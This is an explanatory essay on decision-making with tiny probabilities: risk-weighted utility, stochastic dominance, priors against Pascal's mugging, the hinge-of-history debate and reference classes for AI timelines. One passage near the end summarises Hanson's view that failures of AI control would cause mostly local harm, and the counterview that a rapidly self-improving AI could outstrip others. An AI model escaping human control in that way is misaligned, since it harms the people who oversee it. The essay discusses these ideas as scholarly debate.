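The philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), proposes a rule that lets people care more about the worse outcomes of a gamble than its expected utility would allow. For a gamble with two outcomes, her formula is

risk-weighted utility = worse outcome + r(p) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

Here p is the chance of the better outcome, outcomes are measured in utility, and the function r describes the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might use r(p) = p².

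Suppose the donor squares probabilities in this way and counts every unit of good equally. A 1% chance of 50,000 units is then worth 0.0001 × 50,000 = 5 units, so she takes the sure 100. The one-in-a-billion chance of 500 billion is worth only 0.0000005 units, but she would accept it if the prize were more than 10²⁰ units. In general, she prefers a gamble with probability p to the sure 100 whenever its payoff is above 100 ÷ p². With this squaring, Buchak's rule therefore increases the payoff a long shot needs but does not prevent fanaticism. The donor could avoid fanaticism by adding a ceiling on utility, or by setting r to zero for very small probabilities, which means ignoring the best outcomes when their combined probability is very small.

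Squaring probabilities also makes her more sensitive to unlikely disasters. If an option has a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe, her formula gives the catastrophe a weight of about two in a billion, because the square of 0.999999999 is about 0.999999998. The caution that leads her to refuse the mugger's promise could therefore make her more willing to pay because of his threat. Like other departures from expected utility theory, Buchak's rule can also lead to a series of choices that guarantees a loss. Its main attraction is that people often want to secure a decent minimum, which seems sensible, but this supports caution about ordinary risks more than it tells us how to handle extreme ones.

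### When uncertainty about the world settles the choice

An option stochastically dominates another if it has at least as high a chance of reaching each level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level. Suppose a coin toss determines how many lives two options would save. The first saves 10 on heads and 5 on tails, while the second saves 4 on heads and 9 on tails. The first option dominates even though it does worse on tails, because it is sure to save at least 5 lives rather than 4, and has an even chance of saving 10 rather than 9.

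On its own, the rule against choosing a dominated option rarely determines which option to choose. The sure 100 units give the donor a better chance of reaching 100, and the 1% gamble gives her a better chance of reaching 50,000, so neither dominates. But Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, points out that people often care about a total that includes things their choice doesn't affect. A saver choosing an investment fund cares about her total wealth at retirement, which also depends on her other assets. Similarly, someone who cares about the total good in the world is uncertain how much good and bad exists elsewhere.

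That background uncertainty can make one option dominant. Adding a sure 100 units to an uncertain total slightly raises the chance of passing any level, because it only makes a difference if the total was within 100 units below that level. The long shot has a 1% chance of adding anything, but if it succeeds, it can lift the total past the level from as far as 50,000 units below. If the background is spread widely enough and has heavy tails, the long shot raises the chance of passing every level by more than the sure 100 units does, so it dominates.

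How uncertain the background value must be for a gamble to dominate depends on the gamble's odds. With the heavy-tailed bell curve used for the value of unknown lives in the Indus Valley example, the 1% chance of 50,000 units dominates the sure 100 once the middle half of the distribution is about 17,000 units wide. The one-in-a-billion chance of 500 billion has the same expected value but requires a width of about 170 billion. If the background is narrower than that, the donor may choose either the gamble or the sure gain. Tarsney's rule of thumb for an astronomical prize is that the gamble dominates when its probability exceeds the sure gain divided by the width of the middle half of the background distribution, so increasing the prize doesn't help if the probability is too low.

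Tarsney thinks the real background uncertainty is very wide. People don't know how many humans and other animals have lived, or whether their lives were good on the whole, and he estimates that this uncertainty amounts to at least billions of human lives. If a unit is a year of healthy life and a life lasts about seventy such years, an uncertainty of three billion lives is about 210 billion units. On the same type of curve, the donor would then have to take the one-in-a-billion gamble after all. This approach may therefore let people refuse fewer long shots than they hoped.

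Stochastic dominance still permits people to ignore some tiny probabilities. Tarsney gives the example of someone who has a very small chance of carrying a new pathogen that could cause human extinction. If the future is valuable enough, maximising expected value could require her to wear full protective equipment to work every day and never go to a restaurant. The chance that these precautions would prevent extinction is so small compared with their burden that, under stochastic dominance, she is probably free to take them or not.

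The approach also makes the donor's obligations depend on her ignorance of the past, as in the Indus Valley example. She has to accept that the total is what matters, that value adds up, and that the background has heavy enough tails. Someone who uses Barrett's difference-making discounting rejects the first assumption and looks only at the change she makes, so she will sometimes choose an option whose total is stochastically dominated. Barrett admits that some readers will find this unacceptable. Tarsney responds to worries about his own approach by arguing that it needs no assumption about attitudes to risk, since it relies on a principle that almost every rival theory already includes.

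### Permission to refuse

Someone who denies that the donor must take the long shot can still allow her to take it. Tarsney uses "permissivism" for the view that either choice is allowed. He thinks it fits most people's reaction to extreme gambles, which is that a person may reasonably decline them.

Tarsney's argument in the 2026 book combines two results. A full fanatic can make choices that are certain to leave her worse off, as Lin did with her St. Petersburg ticket. Someone who always prefers a large enough sure improvement to a small enough shift in probability ends up with circular preferences, as with the thousand-sided die. Tarsney concludes that both patterns are irrational and that rationality permits a wide range of attitudes between them. For example, the donor may maximise any bounded utility that always rises with value. She may set the bound so high that she behaves like a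 fanatic in every choice she will ever face, or so low that she refuses most long shots.

She may also have no preference between the sure 100 units and the one-in-a-billion gamble. This differs from finding them equally good, because adding a unit to the sure option wouldn't make her prefer it. The usual objection is that she can then make a series of trades that leaves her worse off. She might swap a sure 101 units for the gamble, since she doesn't prefer either, and then swap the gamble for a sure 100. Tarsney answers that she should plan ahead and give up the 101 units only if she intends not to accept 100 later. Her earlier choices then limit her later ones, even though nothing required her to make them. She could still lose a unit by changing her mind, but so could someone with complete preferences.

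The donor may rank any finite list of gambles exactly as an expected-value maximiser would, but she can't always favour sure improvements over small shifts in probability, because on some finite lists, such as the thousand dice, those preferences become circular. Tarsney therefore gives up the common intuition that it is irrational to exchange a guaranteed utopia for a one-in-a-googol chance of something better. On his view, a person may refuse that exchange, but accepting it is not necessarily a mistake.

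## Whether a prior can answer Pascal's mugging

Someone who maximises expected value can refuse to pay the mugger if larger promises become improbable fast enough. If making the promise ten times larger makes it more than ten times less likely to be kept, the larger promise has a lower expected value. In Bostrom's story, Pascal gave every promise the same chance of being kept, however generous it was. A prior under which the chance falls fast enough would have stopped the mugger, but it needs a better justification than not wanting to pay him.

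### Karnofsky's calculation

Karnofsky discussed the mugging in the 2011 GiveWell post that argued for shrinking rough estimates. He measured value in standard deviations of his prior, which was therefore normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Someone claims that an action is worth X, with so little support that the right figure could easily be 0 or 2X, so Karnofsky gave the error a standard deviation of X too. In the formula for a normal prior and a normal error, the claim then gets a weight of 1 ÷ (1 + X²), which gives

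posterior mean = X ÷ (X² + 1)

For large X this is just under 1/X. A claim of 10 is worth about 0.1, a claim of 100 about 0.01, and a claim of 3↑↑↑3 practically nothing. Karnofsky thought this was right, because a threat to harm one person is more believable than a threat to harm a hundred. The expression peaks at 0.5, when X = 1, so a mugger's most persuasive promise would be no better than an ordinary good deed.

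He contrasted this with a common form of caution, allowing a 99.99% chance that the claim is worthless. The action then still has an expected value of 0.0001X, and the mugger can make X as large as he likes.

The result depends on the error growing with the claim. If the error stays at 10, the weight is always 1/101, and a claim of a million is worth about 9,900. Under a normal prior, larger claims are worth less only if the error grows faster than the square root of the claim. Error growth that fast seems right for a mugger who makes up his number, since he could as easily have added another zero, but it need not be right for a careful estimate of something that really is large.

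On a logarithmic scale, which suits charitable projects better, the assumption is more demanding. If the prior has a spread of a factor of ten and claims are typically wrong by a factor of ten, a claim of 10¹⁰⁰ has a posterior median of 10⁵⁰. Karnofsky's result requires assuming that such a claim could easily be wrong by a hundred orders of magnitude.

### The shape of the tail

A normal prior also gives an action only about a 1 in 10²³ chance of being more than ten standard deviations above average. If a standard deviation is one life saved, the prior all but rules out anybody ever having saved more than ten people at once, yet many ships' captains have done so. A believable prior needs a heavier tail, which the mugger might exploit.

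A heavy-tailed prior such as the Cauchy distribution, the bell curve from the Indus Valley example, can barely discount a huge claim. Cook (2010), in *Asymptotic results for Normal-Cauchy model*, showed that with a standard Cauchy prior and normal error of fixed standard deviation σ, the posterior mean approaches the claim X as X grows, with a remaining gap of about 2σ²/X. If σ = 1, a claim of 10 has a posterior mean of about 9.8, compared with 5 under the normal prior. For a claim of 1,000, the Cauchy prior takes off 0.002 and the normal prior takes off 500. So small a discount is sensible for a precise measurement of something unusual, but a mugger's claim isn't a precise measurement.

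It remains to combine a heavy tail with Karnofsky's assumption that the error is as large as the claim. None of the works discussed contains the following calculation. Suppose that the prior is symmetric around zero, and that for large values v its density falls as v^−(1+a), so a smaller a means a heavier tail. The likelihood of a claim X, if the true value is v, is proportional to

exp(−½ × (1 − v/X)²)

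This is 1 when v equals X, 0.61 when v is close to zero, and 0.14 when v is 3X or −X. The claim therefore gives little information about v beyond ruling out values several times larger than X. The posterior is roughly the prior with its tails cut off at a few times X, tilted slightly toward positive values.

The tilt determines the posterior mean. Gains and losses of size v would cancel if the claim didn't favour gains, and for v below X it favours them by an amount proportional to v/X. Values around v therefore contribute about v × (v/X) × v^−(1+a), or v^(1−a) ÷ X. Adding these contributions up to about X gives

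posterior mean ≈ constant × X^(1−a), for a below 2

If a is above 2, the prior has a finite variance, and the posterior mean is about that variance divided by X. With a variance of 1, this is Karnofsky's 1/X. For the standard Cauchy, a is 1, and the posterior mean levels off at about 0.95, which is √(2/π) times the integral of exp(t²/2) from 0 to 1. The table gives posterior means for two large claims, using the prior density (a/2) × (1 + |v|)^−(1+a) for a = 1.5 and a = 0.5.

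| Prior | Claim of 10,000 | Claim of 1,000,000 | As the claim grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | Falls as 1/X |
| Power law, a = 1.5 | 0.035 | 0.0035 | Falls as 1/√X |
| Cauchy, a = 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | Levels off |
| Power law, a = 0.5 | 67 | 670 | Grows as √X |

The dividing line at a = 1 is also where a distribution stops having a finite mean. If a is above 1, moving the tail's cut-off further out hardly changes the average, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number. If a is below 1, the average rises without limit as the cut-off moves out, so he can make it as large as he likes. With a prior that allows only gains, the posterior mean settles at the prior's mean when a is above 1 and grows slowly, as the logarithm of X, when a equals 1. A prior can therefore have a much heavier tail than a normal distribution and still stop the mugger, provided its mean is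 finite.

Records can't establish that a prior's tail is thin enough to answer Pascal's mugging. The power law that Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted to IT projects has a tail exponent of 1.3, which gives a finite mean, but over some stretches of the tail the exponent falls below 1, which would make the mean infinite if it continued. Those data stop at a few hundred times the estimated cost, and the mugger's offer is far beyond anything on record. The probability a prior gives to such an offer therefore depends on how its owner extends the curve past the data.

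### A little doubt about the prior

That dependence led to an objection soon after Karnofsky published his post. Suppose someone is 99.99% sure that the normal prior is right. She still gives a 0.01% chance that a prior with a much heavier tail is better, and that tail may be enough to restore the mugging.

Whether it does depends on how heavy that tail is. Under Karnofsky's assumption about the error, a large claim is about equally likely under either prior, so hearing one barely changes her 0.01% credence in the alternative. If the alternative has a = 1.5, its variance is infinite but its mean is finite, and the claim is still worth almost nothing. If it has a = 0.5, the claim is worth about 0.0001 × 0.67 × √X. That exceeds one standard deviation of the normal prior once X passes about 220 million, and a claim of a googol (10¹⁰⁰) is worth more than 10⁴⁵. A mixture of priors has a finite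 mean only if every prior in it does, so any credence in a prior without a finite mean brings the mugging back. Beckstead and Thomas found the same pattern for theories of value, where a little credence in one unbounded theory makes the whole mixture unbounded.

Her small doubt about the normal prior also keeps her from discounting a good measurement too heavily. Suppose she puts the 0.01% on a Cauchy prior, and a careful measurement with an error of 1 gives a value of 10. This result is so improbable under the normal prior that the odds move to about 80,000 to 1 in favour of the Cauchy. She then expects a value of about 9.8, whereas the normal prior alone would have led her to expect 5.

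One reply is to rule out the heavy tails anyway. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, an EA Forum post, defends extreme confidence that the mugger is lying or mistaken. Its author thinks it obvious that a person may rationally refuse to pay, and argues for building that refusal into the prior because Beckstead and Thomas found problems with every alternative. The post concedes that this won't remove every long shot, because credences may fall too slowly in some cases and new evidence may raise the chance of a large effect. A sceptic can add that wanting to refuse is a reason to act a certain way, not evidence of how likely vast rewards are. A ceiling on utility avoids that objection because it makes expected utility finite however heavy the tail is, but it changes the donor's values rather than her beliefs.

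### When the sum has no answer

Solomonoff induction, the target of Yudkowsky's original mugging, gives a prior with a heavier tail than any power law, because short programs can specify enormous numbers. Peter de Blanc proved that, under such a prior, expected utility does not converge for a broad class of unbounded utility functions. An agent with one of these utility functions has a worse problem than paying muggers, because it cannot rank its actions by expected utility.

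de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considers an agent that gives some probability to every computable hypothesis about its environment. He numbers the programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and defines B(n) as the largest output that any of the first n programs produces. B(n) is a relative of the "busy beaver" numbers, and no program can calculate a function that stays above it. The agent's probabilities, by contrast, can't fall faster than some function that a program can calculate. So again and again along the list, B(n) is larger than 1 divided by the probability of the corresponding hypothesis.

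If utility is unbounded and computable, de Blanc can turn those outputs into hypotheses that fit everything the agent has seen and have utility of at least B(n). For infinitely many of them, probability times utility is at least 1, so the expected-utility sum doesn't converge. He concludes that, under these priors, expected utilities converge for a computable utility function if and only if the function is bounded. More observation doesn't help, because infinitely many such hypotheses always remain.

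de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extends the proof to an agent that acts repeatedly and compares whole policies. If its utility can be arbitrarily high, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined. If it can also be arbitrarily low, every policy's expected utility is undefined. Such an agent can't conclude that it should pay the mugger or that it should refuse, and it has the same trouble deciding whether to cross a road.

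De Blanc lists several possible solutions. The agent could use a utility function that no program can calculate, and he gives an example that is unbounded but has finite expected values. The agent could exclude some computable hypotheses, although he doesn't say which. It could also care about something other than its perceptions. His 2009 proof assumes that utility depends only on perceptions, which he calls perhaps his most questionable assumption. He compares it to caring about one's perception of one's family and not about the family. He thinks a bounded utility function may be the simplest solution.

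Later work on the same kind of agent keeps a similar restriction. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans with a Solomonoff-style prior, to maximise utility functions other than reward. Some utility functions have no optimal policy, so the paper requires utility to be continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the future make little difference to it. The proof also relies on the space of possible histories being compact, so utility must be bounded, because a continuous function on a compact space always is.

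### Hanson's leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason why the probability of a vast effect should fall as fast as the effect grows. If a decision settles the fate of N people, only a few of them can be in a position to make it. Before looking at her own circumstances, a person should therefore put her chance of being in that position at no more than about 1 in N. The expected benefit is then at most about one life, however many lives the mugger promises. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky (2013) calls this a leverage penalty. He allows up to ten people to share responsibility for an outcome and up to ten decisions to settle each person's fate, which raises the limit to 100 in N but does not change the argument.

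The penalty makes it improbable that this particular passer-by decides what a being with magic powers does for N people, but it doesn't require anyone to doubt that such beings exist. It fits Yudkowsky's mugger better than Bostrom's, because Bostrom's promises the extra happy days to Pascal himself. To cover Bostrom's case, one has to count moments of life instead of people, and say that very few evenings in a quadrillion-day life could decide whether the rest of it happens.

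A 1 in N chance of affecting at least N people is a power-law tail with a = 1, which is on the dividing line. Yudkowsky notices that if the mugger's offer is worth one life on average, five dollars is a good price for it. The muggee can do better by offering a penny for a five-hundredth as many lives, because the smaller promise is 500 times as likely to be kept and so is still worth one life. Yudkowsky also notices that the expected values still add up to infinity across all the numbers a mugger might name. He therefore combines the leverage penalty with a complexity penalty, and expects the sums to converge.

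Yudkowsky's main worry is that no amount of evidence a person could take in would overcome such a small prior. In his story, a mugger promises to save a googolplex lives, and the muggee replies that the chance is one in a googolplex. The mugger then tears open the sky and shows himself at the controls of the simulation. The muggee still refuses, because overcoming those odds would take about a googol bits of evidence, far more than a human brain can take in. A few days later, a colleague shows him simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. He rejects those too, because they imply that humanity's descendants could number a googolplex, and he thinks nobody alive today could have that much influence.

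A partial repair is to let the muggee pay while remaining almost certain that the mugger is lying. If the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely when the mugger is honest, seeing it raises the chance that he is honest from 1 in N to a billion in N, where N is the number of lives he promises to save. Paying the five dollars then saves a billion lives on average. How much the muggee is willing to pay depends on the strength of the evidence, not on the number of lives promised.

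Yudkowsky finds this suspiciously clever. He would take the hole in the sky as a sign that he had been wrong to assign a one-in-N prior, rather than update from it, and would listen carefully to the mugger. He admits that this isn't strict Bayesian reasoning but defends it as sensible for a mind that can't work out everything its beliefs imply. He also insists that the mugger has to produce the evidence, since anyone can ask him to imagine it. The repair also has a more ordinary weakness. A mugger who correctly called ten coin tosses would have evidence of about 1,000 to 1, unless the muggee suspected a trick, and under the leverage penalty alone five dollars would then save about a thousand lives in expectation. Refusing the mugger must therefore depend heavily on suspecting tricks and on the penalty for complexity.

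For stakes the size of the visible universe, the leverage penalty hardly matters. Yudkowsky supposes that the reachable galaxies could support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that the hundred billion humans who have lived so far could affect all of it. He puts the prior probability of being one of those humans at about 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming that prior takes 226 bits of evidence, and a person gets far more than that by looking around the room, provided that few beings elsewhere have the same experiences. He warns against dismissing this evidence by assigning oneself to the class of deluded people who think they are important, because no further evidence could then change that assignment.

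### Is this an unusually influential time?

The philosopher William MacAskill reached a more sceptical view by similar reasoning in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2022), where he argues against the claim that people alive now are among the most influential who will ever live. If humanity settles just 0.1% of the stars in the Milky Way, a trillion trillion people may still be to come. Someone who reasons as if she were drawn at random from all of them would put her chance of being among the million most influential at one in a million trillion. MacAskill thinks the evidence that the present is special isn't strong enough to overcome such odds.

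Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, replies that this calculation assumes humanity will survive, while many people call the present a hinge because they think it might not. If the number of future people is uncertain, the prior should be the average of 1/N over the possible values of N (counted in millions of people), which can be far larger than 1 divided by the average N. For example, a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last makes the prior at least 0.1 × 1 million ÷ 7.7 billion, or about 1 in 77,000, which is thirteen orders of magnitude above MacAskill's figure. MacAskill's earlier essay, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), had divided 1 by the average. It treated a 0.01% chance of surviving for a trillion years as a million expected centuries, and so gave the present century a prior of 1 in a million.

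Mogensen's correction doesn't remove the leverage penalty, however. Most of the extra probability comes from futures with few people in them. If the future instead holds a trillion trillion people, the prior chance of being among the million most influential is still one in a million trillion. Overcoming that takes about 60 bits of evidence, which is as much information as a record of 60 coin tosses contains. Living before anyone has settled another star already shows that a person is unusually early.

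MacAskill and Mogensen still disagree about whether being early makes people influential. MacAskill argues that it doesn't, because influence has grown with knowledge and should keep growing. For example, a well-educated European in 1600 knew too little science to guess how to affect the distant future. Mogensen answers that earlier people shape the choices open to later ones, and that MacAskill's comparisons mostly show that the present is more influential than the past. By MacAskill's own sampling argument, that should also have been improbable. According to *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?*, MacAskill acknowledges in a footnote that other reasonable priors would favour the hinge claim more.

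### What a fanatic can say to the mugger

In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek argues that a person who accepts fanaticism still has a defence against Pascal's mugging, even if her prior has no finite mean. He compares two offers. In one, a shifty man asks for pocket change and promises to use magic to save a quadrillion people in another dimension. In the other, a warlord who is withholding medicine from millions of children promises to release it in return for the change if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Kaczmarek stipulates that both offers have the same expected value, but he would refuse the first and accept the second.

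A threshold for tiny probabilities can't separate rare but ordinary events from fantastical ones if both are equally unlikely. Kaczmarek separates them by how much of one's understanding of the world would have to change. Snow in Los Angeles is rare but fits the known laws of nature, whereas magic between dimensions would require new ones. He first measures this change as a distance from the actual world, but finds that a person with 49% confidence in each of two theories of physics could then end up ignoring everything either theory predicts and betting on a third theory that she thinks is 2% likely. He therefore calls an outcome outlandish only if it occurs solely in models of the world that together get a tiny share of her confidence. She may ignore such outcomes but doesn't have to.

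This fits many people's reactions, but it gives up part of fanaticism, since she may now ignore some outcomes however large the payoff. It also brings back a probability threshold, now for models of the world instead of outcomes, and the old question of where to set it. A mugger can also avoid appealing to magic. Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* describes one who exploits research on existential risk and humanity's long-term potential, where vast numbers follow from fairly ordinary physics.

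Another defence concerns the mugger's motives. In the forum discussion *If you accept Fanaticism, how do you respond to Pascal's wager*, a defender of fanaticism accepts Pascal's wager in moral cases but thinks the mugging is avoidable, because it arises only when another agent acts strategically to get what he wants. A decision rule that took account of strategy might refuse him. The writer calls this speculation and offers no such rule. The idea has some appeal, because a person known to pay would soon meet more muggers, and a liar can name as large a number as he likes.

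On this view, Pascal should not have committed himself to a probability before he heard the promise, because a payoff the mugger chose to suit that probability is no evidence that he can deliver it. This explains why a larger promise shouldn't raise Pascal's confidence, but not why it should lower it. If Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that the mugger keeps every promise, however large, waiting to hear the number doesn't change that probability. To justify refusing, he has to rule out that possibility entirely or appeal to something like Hanson's penalty.

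The fanatic's most practical answer is that she should pay the mugger only if her five dollars is more likely to produce a vast reward in his hands than anywhere else. If such rewards are possible at all, physicists looking for them, or people who keep civilisation going long enough to look, seem more likely to find one than the mugger does. She doesn't need any particular prior to say this, because she only has to judge which of two small probabilities is larger. She can therefore refuse the mugger, but she may then feel bound to give the money in her wallet to the physicists.

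## Which past cases count when the technology is new

A donor can set a prior for an ordinary charity by looking up what similar charities achieved. Machines have not yet taken over nearly all human work, so anyone setting a prior for advanced AI has to decide which other events resemble it.

Any case belongs to many classes, and an outcome can be common in one and rare in another. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Suppose an insurer wants to estimate the chance that a 60-year-old woman will live to 85. She smokes, runs marathons and has two parents over 90. Survival rates for smokers, for runners and for children of long-lived parents all differ, and there may be no figures for people who are all three. If the insurer keeps adding details, the woman becomes the only member of her class, leaving no past cases to base an estimate on.

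Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the problem affects all the main interpretations of probability, including versions of the view that probabilities are degrees of belief. It is usually thought to affect only people who define probability as a frequency. Some versions of these interpretations avoid the problem, but they leave it unclear why probabilities should guide anyone's decisions. Hájek proposes treating every probability as conditional. The woman then has one chance of reaching 85 given that she smokes and another given that she runs, and both are correct. He concedes that this doesn't tell the insurer which one to use. The arrival of advanced AI is an individual case, and according to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025), statistical tools can't solve the problem for individual cases, though they can reduce it for someone who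 makes many predictions at once.

Here are four classes that could include it:

| Class | What happened before | Forecast for AI |
|---|---|---|
| New technologies that caused alarm | Most alarms proved exaggerated | Limited harm |
| Predictions that a new world is coming | Allegedly, none came true | No upheaval |
| General-purpose technologies, such as electricity | Factories took decades to reorganise around them | Large but gradual change |
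| Jumps in the growth rate of the world economy | Growth became dozens of times faster | An economy that doubles in weeks or months |

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *I don't get it, seriously I do not understand* used alarms as the reference class, but added that the real disagreement is over how special AI is compared with other technologies. The class of predicted new worlds has a further defect when the prediction is human extinction, because nobody would be left to record a correct one. The recorded success rate would be zero however great the danger had been.

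### Hanson and Yudkowsky

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2005, on a mailing list for futurists, about which past cases count when forecasting AI. Yudkowsky wrote that no past situation was similar enough to the arrival of AI to allow an outside view. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Hanson (2005) suggested a reference class of events that someone had predicted and described as unlike anything else. One could then check how many of those events happened, and how soon. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson had a good idea of the answer before he chose the class, and asked why one shouldn't instead use predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N. For him, an outside view meant looking up what happened the last dozen times somebody tried nearly the same thing.

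Hanson replied by quoting Kahneman and Lovallo's warning against treating important decisions as unique. He thought the inside view was so often bad that even a crude outside view would usually be better, and he compared the crude outside view to the simple linear models that Dawes found often beat expert judgement. But researchers can show that a crude method beats judgement only where they have many similar cases with known results, and Yudkowsky complained that there are none for AI.

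Hanson's best-known class consists of changes in the rate of growth. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he writes that world output doubled about every 900 years for most of the past seven millennia, then sped up within a few centuries to double about every 15 years. In figures that Yudkowsky quotes from him, which go further back, animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the population of human hunters every 230,000 years, and that of farmers every 860 years. Hanson inferred that the next period of growth would have a doubling time of one or two weeks.

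Those figures contain three speed-ups, of about 150, 270 and 57 times. Dividing today's doubling time of 15 years by each gives new doubling times of roughly five, three and fourteen weeks. Three cases can't narrow the forecast much, and the three series measure different things (brain size, population and economic output). But these cases make it harder to dismiss a great acceleration as unprecedented.

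Hanson's *An Outside View of AI Control* (2017) reaches a much calmer conclusion about whether people will keep control of AI. It compares advanced software with past devices and organisations. Most devices do narrow tasks, and when one fails it mainly harms its users. Organisations with broad tasks can drift from their purpose, but in peacetime this mostly hurts their participants. Hanson therefore expects failures of AI control to do local harm, such as an investor losing money in a firm that let AI make its decisions. He also doubts that early work on the problem would help much, since people a thousand years ago could have done little to prepare for controlling a modern company.

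His conclusion depends on his starting assumptions that the world is mostly peaceful and that no single AI rapidly improves itself until it far outstrips all the others. Many people who worry about AI expect such rapid improvement, and a reference class of ordinary organisations provides no information about how likely it is.

Yudkowsky (2010), in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, called disputes over which reference class to use "reference class tennis". One LessWrong user had dismissed the idea of an intelligence explosion by grouping it with beliefs in a coming new world. Hanson grouped it with the arrival of farming and industry. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose a class, he would group self-improving AI with the origin of life and the start of human design, and would conclude that anyone who expects things to go on as before will look far too conservative. Whatever happens,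 people will be able to pick a class that fits the outcome afterwards. He preferred to reason about causes and make weak, vague predictions.

Yudkowsky accepted the outside view where researchers had tested it. In one experiment, people who made detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, and people who simply gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. In cases like this, the forecaster is predicting another instance of something that has already happened many times in similar conditions. Yudkowsky denied that such experiments show anything about extrapolating from farming to AI. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a later LessWrong post, argues that the planning fallacy shows the value of correcting for a known bias but does not justify extrapolating trends in general.

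Hanson answered in the comments that he had spent years engaging with Yudkowsky's arguments and had never tried to end the discussion. He described a scale running from outside views, which use categories based on surface features that have proved useful before, to inside views, which use more theoretical categories and longer chains of inference. He suggested comparing the track records of the categories, including Yudkowsky's "intelligence" and "self-improving".

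Yudkowsky is right that success at predicting homework doesn't carry over to every reference class. But his causal reasoning is also untested on cases this far from past experience, and its vagueness makes it hard to test. Hanson's suggestion is more useful for settling the dispute, although someone still has to choose which past arguments count as similar.

### One phrase for several methods

People use "outside view" for methods with very different evidence behind them. In *Taboo “Outside View”*, Kokotajlo argued for dropping the phrase for this reason. Besides forecasting from a reference class, people used it for extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several models, correcting for a bias and distrusting ideas because they sound strange. Studies of reference classes don't show that an idea's strangeness is good evidence against it.

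These methods can also conflict. Someone who extrapolates from recent AI test scores may expect rapid progress, while someone who looks at how long ambitious research projects usually take may expect to wait decades, and both can claim to be taking the outside view. Kokotajlo also quoted someone who said that people must rely on outside views because nobody has seen an AI take-off. He thought this was backwards, since an outside view works best when there have been many similar cases.

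A defender of the phrase could reply that most of these methods involve checking one's reasoning against something external, which is useful. That is a reason to use all of them and to say which one produced a given number.

### Averaging over classes

A forecaster who can't choose one reference class can use several. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, did this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and learned only how much effort went into the research each year and that nobody had built AGI. He then asked what chance that person should give to AGI being built by the end of 2036.

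Davidson started from Laplace's rule of succession, a method for estimating the chance of success from past successes and failures. The rule treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Before any trials, it assumes that every chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely, which makes the first year's chance one-half. After 64 years of failure, it gives AGI a 20% chance in the next 16 years. But in 1956 it would have given AGI a 91% chance within ten years. Davidson considered that absurd, because ambitious projects rarely succeed so quickly.

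He therefore replaced the one-half with a lower first-trial probability, 1 in N. In the simplest version, after n years of failure,

chance of success next year = 1 ÷ (N + n)

chance of success within m years = m ÷ (N + n + m − 1)

With N = 300, n = 64 and m = 16, the chance by 2036 is 16 ÷ 379, or 4.2%. The 64 years of failure lower the chance for the next year only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364, because somebody who thought the problem was that hard would not have expected success by 2020.

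The choice of N is where the reference classes come in. Davidson used four:

| Reference class | First-trial probability | Chance of AGI by 2036 | His view of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technology a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1/3000 (lower bound), 1/300 (conservative), 1/50 (optimistic) | 0.5%, 4.2%, 12% | Most informative |
| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Below 8.9% | Weakly informative |
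| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 7.7% | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 6.4% | Least informative |

The mathematical conjectures have the best data, but proving one has little in common with building AGI. Ambitious technologies are a more relevant class, but Davidson had only 11 examples, with a median completion time of 75 years. He had picked them from successful fields, so he adjusted for that in his conservative estimate. His figures from this class alone run from 0.5% to 12%, so the choice of class mattered less than what he inferred from it.

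He combined the classes by judgement and settled on 1 in 300, with a plausible range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. He then varied what counts as a trial. Counting growth in researchers' total work raised the central estimate from 4% to 8%, and counting growth in computing power raised it to 15%, because he expected both to grow quickly before 2036.

Davidson's last step was to average over forecasting rules. Each rule gets a starting weight, which falls if the years of failure were unlikely under that rule. Suppose two rules, with first-trial probabilities of 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, start with equal weight. The chance of 64 straight failures is 61% under the first and 94% under the second, so the weights move from 50:50 to about 39:61. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 4.4%, compared with 5.2% if the weights had stayed equal. He chose his own starting weights by intuition, including 10% on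 AGI being impossible. His mixture gave 8%, and other inputs he found plausible gave 1% to 18%.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a visual guide to the method, objected that it makes no sense to speak of a "first trial" for AGI, let alone its probability. Davidson answers this kind of worry by saying that the trials need not be literal. The method assigns probabilities to different amounts of time or effort that AGI might require, and he argues that the inputs affect the result much more than the assumption of repeated trials does. He also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. These gave much lower chances at first, but after a few decades their estimates of success in the next trial were within a factor of two of those from his main model.

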